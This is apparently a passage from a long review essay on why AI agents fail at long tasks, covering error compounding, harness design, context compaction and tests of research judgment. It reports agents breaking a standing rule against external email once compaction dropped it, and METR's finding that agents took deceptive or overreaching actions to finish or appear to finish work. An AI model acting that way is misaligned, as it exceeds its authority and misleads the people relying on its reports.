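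The data don't show that, however. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, and the mixture above also produces a falling overall rate even though the risk never changes during any one task. Zhao proves the stronger result that if a model's ratio is below 0.25, as it is for most of the models in the table, the same success curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task, so measuring the curve more precisely can't settle which it is.

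The choice of curve matters a great deal for anyone who needs high reliability. If an AI system has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes on Ord's original model, but around 20 seconds on METR's curve with the slope METR found for Opus 4.6. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as METR's. There are far too few tasks to distinguish between these curves.

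### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs provide information that the success curve doesn't. If the risk of failure were constant, the chance that two separate runs of a task both succeed would equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. This holds even when some tasks are much harder than others, provided the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length.

In METR's data, Zhao finds that two runs of a task both succeed more often than one run of a task twice as long, whereas a constant failure rate would make these equally likely. For GPT-5 on the older suite, two successes on one task were about as likely as a single success on a task 1.2 times as long. When Zhao used runs from separate batches, the difference from a constant rate was statistically clear for all five leading models in the older suite, but for only three of the five that could be tested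 this way in the newer one. It wasn't clear for any of the ten leading models in the newer suite when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, so the finding may partly reflect poor estimates of task length.

If the effect is real, it has two possible explanations. Mistakes may come faster as a run continues, perhaps because earlier mistakes lead to more. Or long tasks may be harder from the first step because they involve more files and instructions. A pass or fail at the end can't distinguish between these explanations, so Zhao's experiment recorded how far each run got before going wrong.

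The task was a chain of simple arithmetic steps. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and carries the result to the next step. Zhao took 100 chains of 48 steps, made a shorter version of each by keeping only the first 24, and had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempt every version eight times. In the first experiment, the model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, and in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48.

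The same happened in three repetitions with new chains. With gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model, the gap was 31.5 percentage points for chains of 48 and 96 steps. In one of the Qwen runs, being part of a longer task made steps 19 to 24 harder, raising their failure rate from 1.8% in the short version to 13.4% in the long one.

Most of the effect on Qwen came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. On gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the effect. When Zhao gave Qwen the correct number at step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, the failure rate dropped back to that of a short task. To use this method, someone would have to know that the intermediate number was right.

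In at least some of the long chains, mistakes also came faster in the second half, which supports the idea that risk can rise during a task. The other results don't fit p^n, because *p* itself depended on *n*. Even sums that didn't use one another's results became slightly less accurate in a longer list, and Zhao could not establish that dependence made the effect worse. These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so nobody knows how large the effect is in agents doing software work.

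### Bad plans and bad execution

A chain of sums like Zhao's gives the agent its plan, which is to do the next sum. In most work the agent must also decide what the steps are, and for several years the best-known criticism of language models was that they couldn't do this at all.

Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that a language model can't reliably produce or check plans by itself, and should instead propose candidates for a separate program to verify. Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, a set of formal planning problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks one legal move at a time. GPT-4 solved roughly a third of the block problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words, leaving the logic unchanged, it solved almost none. This suggested that the model was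 relying on familiar descriptions of the puzzle.

Reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, soon scored higher. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary block problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only about 24%. A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp reported in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier LLMs* that GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA, a strong conventional planning program, on problems from an international competition. Disguising the names still hurt its performance, but less than it had hurt earlier models. The unqualified claim that language models can't plan is therefore a much poorer description of the models of 2026 than of those of 2023, which it fits fairly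 well. The drop on longer plans is still relevant to the view that errors build up over dependent steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a long task when given the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then keeps a running total as new words arrive. Even so, accuracy per step fell as the task went on. They conclude that many failures on lengthened simple tasks are failures of execution and shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model can't reason.

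The growing record explained only part of the decline. To look for other causes, the researchers altered the record to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. A model went on to make more errors when the record held more wrong answers that appeared to be its own. Making the model larger didn't remove this effect. Letting it reason before answering reduced the effect and also let it do many more steps in one go. With reasoning, GPT-5 did more than 1,000 steps and Claude Sonnet 4 did 432 in the September 2025 comparison.

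When one error makes another more likely, errors are not independent and tend to cluster. For the same average error rate, clustering makes perfect runs more common. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps on average. If the errors are independent, 37% of 100-step runs contain none. If they come in bursts of five, a burst begins at only one step in 500, and 82% of runs contain none. Clustering also makes the bad runs much worse, because the agent is more likely to make another mistake just when it needs to notice and undo the last one. Zhao's two models reasoned before answering and still did worse on longer chains, so reasoning evidently doesn't remove every effect of length.

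### Software work and document work

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested the effect of task length using tasks closer to ordinary office and software work. It covered ten open-weight models and 396 tasks. The tasks were split equally among software, web research and document processing, and also among four bands of estimated human time, from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted each task three times with each of two harnesses, for a total of 23,392 completed runs.

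With the simpler harness, average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 60%, then 51%, and was 52% on the longest. The average conceals large differences between kinds of work. Khanal and colleagues also gave partial credit, weighting each subtask by its importance:

| Kind of work | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
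| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Software scores halved while document scores hardly changed, probably because the time a task takes a person poorly predicts how many actions an agent needs. Document tasks that took people 45 to 60 minutes could need only four to eight tool calls, whereas software tasks that took people the same time needed 15 to 25. A person has to read every page of five long specifications, but an agent can load each one in a single step. This supports the view that errors build up over *steps* and counts against Ord's use of human minutes as a general measure of exposure to failure.

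The experiment's budget of 120,000 input tokens per run may exaggerate the drop on software tasks. If the budget counts the whole record again each time the harness sends it, a run that added 1,000 tokens a step would use up the budget after 15 steps, about when the longer software tasks were getting started.

Khanal and colleagues also claim that reliability falls faster than p^n predicts. They treat the 30-to-120-minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones and raise each model's short-task success rate to the fourth power. This predicts a 33% success rate for Qwen3 30B, which scored 22%. But the general claim isn't supported, because eight of the ten models scored above their predicted rates, and only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air scored below. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, for example, scored 63% against a prediction of about 30%. The factor of four is also a guess, since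 many of the longer tasks took people more than ten times as long as the short ones.

The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign that one error leads to others. But because these runs ended so early, the result fits at least as well with Zhao's finding that longer tasks are harder from early on.

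Some runs did deteriorate later. Khanal and colleagues define a "meltdown" as a sudden increase in disorder in an agent's last five tool calls, for instance when it switches between reading, searching and writing with no evident purpose. The strongest models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, apparently because they tried more ambitious strategies. A harness that let agents keep a scratchpad didn't improve long-task scores for any of the ten models.

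*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) presents HORIZON, a diagnostic benchmark intended to classify the causes of failures, which counting failures can't reveal. Earlier studies had mostly catalogued errors within one field, such as coding or web browsing. HORIZON's taxonomy covers several fields and draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a system can break and the effects of each.

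Informed people often disagree about why a long run failed. When people labelled the same runs, their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable for this kind of work. A language model that read the full record agreed with the human labels at 0.84. Disagreement among people is unsurprising because the visible error may come fifty steps after the decision that caused it. Any exact percentage of failures due to "planning" or "memory" is therefore somewhat suspect.

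### What a small improvement is worth

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the arithmetic that makes long tasks look hopeless also makes small improvements in per-step accuracy very valuable. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is n = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
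| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Halving the error rate per step doubles the length of job an agent can complete with the same chance of success. On a test of 200 single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy would mean one wrong answer instead of two, which most people would dismiss as noise. Progress on short tests can therefore seem to be running out while agents are becoming useful for much longer work.

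In Ord's model, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is the same as a failure rate that halves every 3.6 months, which removes most of the conflict with the view that the limit moves with each model. A half-life of 40 hours means a 1.7% chance of failing in each hour of human work. To do a 40-hour task with 99% reliability, an agent would need to lower that chance to about 0.025%, which would take six more halvings, or 22 months at the current pace. With the shallower curve that METR fitted to Opus 4.6, the same goal would take 11 doublings, or more than three years.

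Compounding errors would impose a lasting limit only if the per-step error rate stopped falling. The formula p^n doesn't imply that it will, and METR's trend so far suggests it hasn't. Zhao's experiment gives a reason for caution, since an error rate measured on short tasks may be too low for long ones, and the table would then overstate how well systems do on long tasks.

An agent's chance of completing a long task also depends on how many of its errors it corrects. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors before they do any damage, its effective error rate is 0.1%. Its chance of completing 100 steps is then 90%, compared with 37% if it repaired none, even though it makes errors just as often.

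## The view that the limit lies in the software around the model

The harness partly determines how many of its own errors an agent repairs. If it runs the tests after every edit, the agent learns of a mistake before building on it. The agent may redo finished parts of a task, or leave out unfinished ones, when the harness fails to record which are finished. Many engineers therefore trace failures on long tasks to how the harness keeps track of the goal, the rules, the finished parts and the remaining ones.

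Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that the harness often limits how long a task an agent can complete. In their view, noticing and recovering from failures matters more than the quality of each step. They also say that how much the model and the harness each contribute is still an open question.

### Two models in four harnesses

The plainest evidence comes from running one model in several harnesses. WeaveBench is a benchmark of 114 computer tasks that each need both a graphical desktop and typed commands. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, reproduce its official results, which include two models in the same four harnesses:

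| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 41.2% | 14.9% |
| OpenClaw | 35.1% | 33.3% |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Codex | 13.2% | 35.1% |

Opus 4.7 scores nearly three times as high as GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, and roughly the reverse is true in Codex. Averaged over the four harnesses, the models are less than a point apart. Each model does best in its own maker's harness, so some of the gap probably reflects how familiar a model is with the tools, and not necessarily how well the harness keeps track of the work.

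### Ways to keep the state of a job

The usual method is compaction, in which the model continues from its own summary. Most harnesses start it when the record fills 90 to 95% of the context window. Some also replace old tool results with a placeholder but keep the original tool request, so the record still shows what the model looked up.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of compaction inside OpenCode, an open-source harness. The agents had to reproduce research papers, rebuild programs or train small models. Lowering the compaction threshold from 380,000 tokens to 160,000 raised the number of compactions per run from two or fewer to between 15 and 28 for the GPT models. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, hardly changed. But GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window,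 scored only 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

No other version beat plain summarising, and some did worse. Deleting the model's earlier reasoning before the summary cut GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43. The study used only three papers and two programs, with two runs per setting, so it could easily have missed moderate effects.

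Salle and colleagues think compaction does so little damage because the agent's progress is saved on disk. An agent that no longer remembers writing a function can open the file and read it. Notes and task lists are a deliberate way to save progress like this. A March 2026 Anthropic engineering post describes an early harness in which one agent turned a product specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left files for the next session. Such notes need upkeep, because old entries can contradict new ones. Chen and colleagues cite a test of seven memory systems in which many related facts could interfere with one another. Average accuracy was 27.9%, and it got worse as later text revised the facts.

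A harness can also clear the context completely and start a new session from a written handover that describes the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic adopted this because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared what it estimated to be the end of its context window. Compaction didn't stop this, but starting a new session did. The method takes extra time and tokens, and the new session has only the information in the handover and the files.

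Context folding removes finished work from the record. The agent opens a branch for one subtask, does the work there, and returns a short result. The harness then drops the branch's steps. In the sales project described earlier, an agent writing the reader for one old system might try ten ways of decoding its dates. After folding, the main record would need only the location of the finished reader and the format of its output. Unlike compaction, which can happen in the middle of a repair, folding happens at the end of a subtask, when it should be easier to tell what later steps will need. But if the branch also revealed that this system stores refunds separately, and the short result leaves that out, the forecasts will be less accurate. Salle and colleagues note that folding has outperformed summarising in earlier research, but that the tasks were question answering and web search, where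 the agent received the long input at the start.

### Surviving a crash

A job that lasts for weeks also has to survive failures of the computer it runs on. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* explains the standard remedy. The runtime, the software that executes the agent's program, records the result of every step that interacts with the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning, but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, until the program reaches the point where it stopped. If the parts-ordering agent crashed while waiting for the manager's approval, it wouldn't have to ask the suppliers for quotes again.

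The hosted service in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* stores a log of every event separately from the harness and the machine that runs the agent's code. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. The log also preserves whatever compaction removed, so the agent can retrieve a lost detail, but only if it detects that something is missing. When Salle and colleagues saved the full record to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it, scores didn't rise, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

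The work can still be wrong. If the agent misreads a price per box as a price per part, the runtime will save the misreading and restore it after every crash. A correct record can also go out of date, for example if the supplier raises the price during the three-week wait. And if the process crashes after the supplier receives the order but before the runtime records the reply, the record won't show whether the order went through, and trying again might buy the parts twice. To handle these cases, the agent has to check the record against the real world, and the program has to tell it when to check.

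### A rule lost in a summary

Files preserve the agent's progress better than they preserve its instructions. A half-built program shows what the agent has done, but it doesn't record the user's instruction not to search the internet.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026; not the Chen of the survey) follows one such loss from start to finish. A company's office assistant has a standing rule never to send email outside the company. Early in the session, someone asks it to forward a draft contract to an external lawyer. It refuses and sends the draft to a colleague instead. It then reads files and calls tools for several thousand more tokens, until the harness compacts the record. The summary covers the current work accurately but omits the rule. When someone repeats the request, the assistant emails the contract to the lawyer.

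Chen tested seven models on nine tasks of this kind. None broke the rule while it was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In 18 of the 81 compacted runs that Chen examined more closely, the summary kept the rule, and the agent always obeyed it. In the other 63, the summary dropped the rule, and the agent broke it 40% of the time.

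Two further experiments point to the missing rule, rather than a shorter or older context, as the cause. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompressed record of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, but it never did so when the rule was put back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports the same pattern for five models in four kinds of work. Agents were as safe with summaries that kept the limits on their authority as with the full record, and they exceeded their authority much more often only when the summaries left those limits out.

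Chen's rates are probably higher than most users would see, because the test used very short summaries. Violations fell from 28% to 7% as the limit on summary length rose from 15 words to 300. But rules also disappear under more realistic conditions. In one of the benchmarks that Salle and colleagues used, the agent gets three rules against cheating. On average, about one was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. In recorded sessions between real users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

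When Chen's harness reinserted the rule after each compaction, which took only about 47 tokens, violations returned to zero for all seven models. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses don't compact, didn't decay either. It is harder to recognise which of a user's passing remarks are rules.

### LongHorizon-Harness

In Zhao's arithmetic experiment, a fresh start restored a model's accuracy, but only because someone supplied a correct intermediate result. LongHorizon-Harness tries to obtain such results for real computer work. Ma and colleagues, most of whose team works at Alibaba's mapping division, divide the job among three roles and normally use the same model for each. A round goes as follows:

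1. The manager reads the original request, the current task state and the reports of earlier audits. It has no access to the computer itself. It writes a contract for one subtask, stating the goal, the conditions for completion and the limits on what the work may change.
2. The executor, a Claude Code session with an empty context, has up to 30 minutes to carry out the contract, then reports what it did.
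3. The auditor also starts with an empty context. It reads the executor's report but not the record of its steps, and inspects the files, programs or screen without permission to alter the work. It then labels the contract complete, incomplete or blocked.
4. The manager updates the task state, marking a requirement as complete only when a clean audit supports it. The harness discards the executor's record, and the manager writes the next contract, asks the user for something or ends the job.

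A job can take up to 25 rounds. In one WeaveBench task, the plain Claude Code harness clicked on an unresponsive dialog box in a network-analysis program for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. LongHorizon-Harness recorded the failed attempt and the evidence still missing. Later executors looked for that evidence directly, and the run scored 0.92.

| Benchmark and model | Plain harness | LongHorizon-Harness | Change in tokens used |
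| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WeaveBench, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0, Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many (output only) |
| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | not reported |

The most impressive fair comparison is on WeaveBench, where the number of tasks passed rose from 59 to 92 with the same model, executor software and permissions. (Both Qwen runs had administrator rights that the official runs lacked, so their scores can't be compared with those in the earlier table.) Some of the gain may come from using more than twice as many tokens, but extra computation can't explain the smaller gain on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The OSWorld results are weaker evidence because the plain agents could use only the screen, while LongHorizon-Harness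 also had a command line.

The harness mainly helped Qwen on tasks it had almost completely failed, and did little on tasks where it was already doing well. On WeaveBench's 17 game tasks, Qwen's mean score rose from 0.524 to 0.733, above the 0.680 that Opus 4.7 scored in plain Claude Code. Almost all of the increase came from six tasks on which plain Qwen had scored 0.04 or less. On the other 11, the average gain was about 0.01, and six scores fell.

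LongHorizon-Harness also made some results worse. On the 34-task OSWorld subset, it raised the number of tasks Opus 4.7 fully completed from seven to 12, but scores fell on three of the original seven, two of them to zero. On Terminal-Bench's mathematics tasks, Qwen's successes fell from 11 of 12 runs to nine. Ma and colleagues explain that if the manager misreads the task, the auditor checks the work against the wrong contract, which can produce "a confidently verified wrong answer".

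Ma and colleagues didn't test the harness with any component removed, so their results can't show whether the improvement came from the auditor, the fresh contexts or the written task state. A simpler harness with the same number of attempts might have done as well.

### OneDayAgent

In *OneDayAgent*, Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2026) did remove some, but not all, of their harness's components. The harness handles everyday requests such as researching a topic and revising a slide deck. It divides each request into at most six subtasks and works through them in order. Each subtask passes on only its answer and its files. If the record reaches 90% of a 128,000-token budget, the harness summarises the older part and keeps the last three rounds of action word for word. At the end, it assembles the result and has the model check it against the original request. If the check fails, the agent gets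 up to three attempts to repair the specific defect.

They tested it on AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark of 104 tasks on which a language model grades the work against 767 specific criteria. All four versions below used the model GLM-5.2:

| Version | Mean score | Mean time | Tasks scoring zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No subtasks, no final check | 0.771 | 27.6 min | 9 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 min | 3 |
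| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 min | 2 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 min | 5 |

The full OneDayAgent harness scored five points more than the simplest version and took nearly twice as long. Adding only the final check to the simplest version produced most of that gain and took two extra minutes. The simplest version still beat the full harness on 12 tasks.

These differences may be partly due to chance. In the version with only the final check, about four of the 104 tasks went to repair, yet the number of zero scores fell by seven. Repairs can't explain the whole drop, so the scores must vary from run to run. Zheng and colleagues give no error margins for them.

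They left the memory functions on throughout, because without them runs overflowed the context or lost their state and couldn't finish. This gives the harness view basic support, since a model can't do this work without some way to manage its context, but it doesn't show that a better memory system would beat an ordinary one. The "simplest" version is already a capable harness, and the study includes no run of GLM-5.2 in an outside harness such as Claude Code.

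Changing the model had a larger effect than removing these components. In the full harness, five models scored between 0.613 and 0.821, a range four times as wide as the gain from subtasks and checking together. However, the models ranged in size from 9 billion parameters to 744 billion for GLM-5.2.

### What better models no longer need

If harnesses held back the best models, those models should have longer time horizons in heavily engineered products than in METR's general-purpose test software. METR (2026) checked this in February by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and looks at the result. It also ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which has several copies of the model propose and rate options for each action, then carries out the best one.

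METR then resampled the results many times and recalculated the horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, essentially a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

Time horizon estimates are imprecise, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. METR also notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while its tests run the agent without human input. Some features seemed to hinder the model. Claude Code encourages the model to keep a to-do list, and in one run Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last of four steps but submitted it anyway. Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that just polishing the harness would have multiplied the time horizons of these two models.

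WeaveBench's official results support the same conclusion when the harness stays fixed. In the OpenClaw harness, GPT-5.1-codex passed 1.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.2-codex 6.1%, GPT-5.3-codex 18.4%, GPT-5.4 22.8% and GPT-5.5 33.3%. Newer models alone raised the pass rate by 31.5 points, about the same as the 29 points that Qwen gained from LongHorizon-Harness.

New models can also make parts of a harness unnecessary. When Anthropic moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, the tendency to finish early disappeared, and the fresh sessions that had been essential became, in the company's words, "dead weight". Anthropic's next harness for Opus 4.5 used a planner, a builder that worked on one feature at a time, and an evaluator that tried out the result. When asked for a video-game maker, this harness produced one with a playable game. A single agent produced one in which the game didn't respond to the controls,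 though the run cost less than a twentieth as much. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also dropped the feature-by-feature structure, and the builder still worked coherently for more than two hours.

These are one engineer's judgments of a few applications, and they were mixed. When the engineer first cut the harness back drastically, the results got worse. The planner remained useful with Opus 4.6, because without it the builder attempted less ambitious programs. The evaluator had become a waste of money on work the model could do reliably alone, but it still caught real faults in harder parts. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

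## The view that people still supply the judgment

The evaluator in Anthropic's harness could find the broken record button because everyone agrees what a record button should do. It didn't have to decide whether a music program was worth building, or whether anyone would enjoy using this one. On this view, people still have to make such decisions, because no quick test settles them and agents make them badly.

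In the sales project, a program can check in seconds that the six readers keep every refund, but not whether the company should forecast by region or by product, or whether the forecasts are reliable enough to base hiring on. The first real evidence comes when the year's sales are in, and by then many other decisions have affected them. If the original choice was wrong, faster agents only reach the wrong result sooner. A better harness doesn't fix this either, since LongHorizon-Harness's auditor would approve work that met a misguided contract.

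Long projects also tend to contain more of these choices. A two-hour bug fix often comes with a failing test that defines success, but hardly anyone can write such a test for six months of research. METR's time horizons could therefore keep doubling while people still choose the projects and judge the results.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding a program, finding security flaws or making code faster. They were significantly weaker at challenges that called for strategic judgment. In early 2026, METR studied models that included internal ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it based its findings on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies.

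If that split lasts, extending a trend in verifiable tasks is weak evidence of when agents could run an open-ended project. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said in November that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

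### Why training may favour work that a program can check

The usual explanation for the split is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The method needs a score that a computer can produce, preferably quickly and easily. Newsroom America, summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply to choosing a new research direction, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

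If the tests for a piece of code take one minute, one machine can score 1,440 attempts a day, or about 260,000 in six months. If a research project takes six months to show whether it was worth doing, the same machine can score only one in that time. A company could run thousands of projects at once, at enormous expense, but it would still wait six months for the first score.

That score would also be hard to learn from. A project that involved 500 decisions and ended badly may have failed because of one bad decision, fifty, or just bad luck. Training can average out the luck and find which choices tend to come before success when it has thousands of attempts to learn from, but it mostly can't when each attempt takes so many resources that only a handful are practical.

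A company can have a person or another model grade the work immediately, in place of the missing test. The agent then learns whatever earns a good grade, which may include sounding convincing. METR's progress report gives some reason to worry about this. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the work or appear to have finished it.

Epoch AI's work on whether progress has accelerated offers a modest test of the explanation. Besides the three measures on which progress sped up, it examined WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Progress there didn't speed up in the same way, perhaps because companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. Yet a program can score WeirdML too. The result therefore suggests that a computable score isn't enough, and that companies also have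 to train on that kind of work. (Epoch AI warns that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.)

### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. The task resembles METR's own work. A good design has to measure something that matters, and no program can confirm that it does.

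METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-written designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The outlet also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These findings are compatible if a design can clear METR's bar and still not be good enough for METR to use. It also matters how many human designs would pass the same test, since researchers discard many of their colleagues' ideas.

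In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a collection of rated arguments that METR (2026) had included in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which was built to test reasoning about questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one. It grades arguments instead of conclusions because people who disagree about free will can often agree that a particular objection is bad.

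The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Human experts rated how central each critique's target was, how much the critique weakened that target, whether the critique's claims were correct and how clear it was, then gave it an overall score from 0 to 1. Rating a short example took them 5 to 15 minutes.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to, and all of her beliefs are true. The first critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts scored this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only reports what somebody believes. A better critique, which scored between 0.95 and 1, points out that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia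 thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9 for strength and full marks for correctness. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which the model reached the wrong conclusion without thinking very much.

To score a model, they compare its ranking of the critiques of each text with a human ranking. If *h* is the human's overall score for a critique, the error for one text is

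E = (1/N) × Σ |hᵢ − hⱼ|

where *N* is the number of pairs of critiques and the sum covers only the pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. Reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which Cooper rated 0 and 1, adds a full point to the sum. Reversing two critiques rated 0.4 and 0.5 adds only 0.1. The final score is the average over all texts.

In the first experiments with the dataset, in 2025, models with greater general ability also judged arguments better, so this kind of judgment was improving along with their other abilities. But letting models reason before they answered usually didn't help. Reasoning models had made rapid progress in mathematics and coding, and if their skill carried over freely to open-ended questions, reasoning should have improved their judgment of arguments too.

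The scores may also overstate the models' ability. Long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could score well by recognising the style. "Human performance" also depends heavily on one person, Cooper, who supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, and the models were ranked by their agreement with Cooper's ratings.

### Choosing between research proposals

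Judgment about which experiment to run matters more as agents make experiments easier to set up, because the computing power to run them is still scarce. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure this skill, describes it as a multiplier on computing power. If one experiment in 20 teaches a laboratory something useful, choosing experiments well enough to raise this to one in ten is worth as much as doubling the laboratory's computing power.

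*TastyBench* measured papers' value by how quickly they gained citations. Models read pairs of paper summaries and predicted which paper would gain citations faster. They were quite bad at it, though the researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers instead. The researchers scored proposals for experiments, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only labels in which the researchers reported strong confidence. That left 92 pairs of proposals, and a model had to pick the one the researchers preferred in each. Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. An experienced researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

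Suppose a judge recognises the preferred proposal in a share *q* of the pairs and guesses on the rest. The judge's score is then *q* + (1 − *q*)/2. Under this model, the researchers' score of 77% corresponds to recognising which proposal their colleagues would prefer in 54% of the pairs, and Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to recognising it in 20%.

Even Fable 5's 60% may be too high. With 92 pairs, that is about 55 correct answers, and guessing would get at least that many right roughly 4% of the time.

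*TASTE* measures agreement with experts' preferences, and the experts could be wrong about which proposals would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The commenter thought this was too little for either to form a considered opinion. That objection weakens *TASTE* as a measure of the best judgment an agent could produce over a long run, but it doesn't explain why people did better in ten minutes.

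### METR on Claude Mythos 5.2

METR's evaluations of individual models show the same difference between checkable work and other work. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

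By late September METR had tested Claude Mythos 5.2, and METR (2026) published its findings in November. METR called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". It relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. A stopwatch and a measure of the trained model's quality settle who wins that competition. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. (METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.)

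The second conclusion is only weak evidence that people still supply the judgment. Fully automating research is an extremely high standard, and a model could fall short of it as easily through unreliable execution as through poor judgment. METR's remark about Mythos 5's measures of success is better evidence because METR identifies the specific fault.

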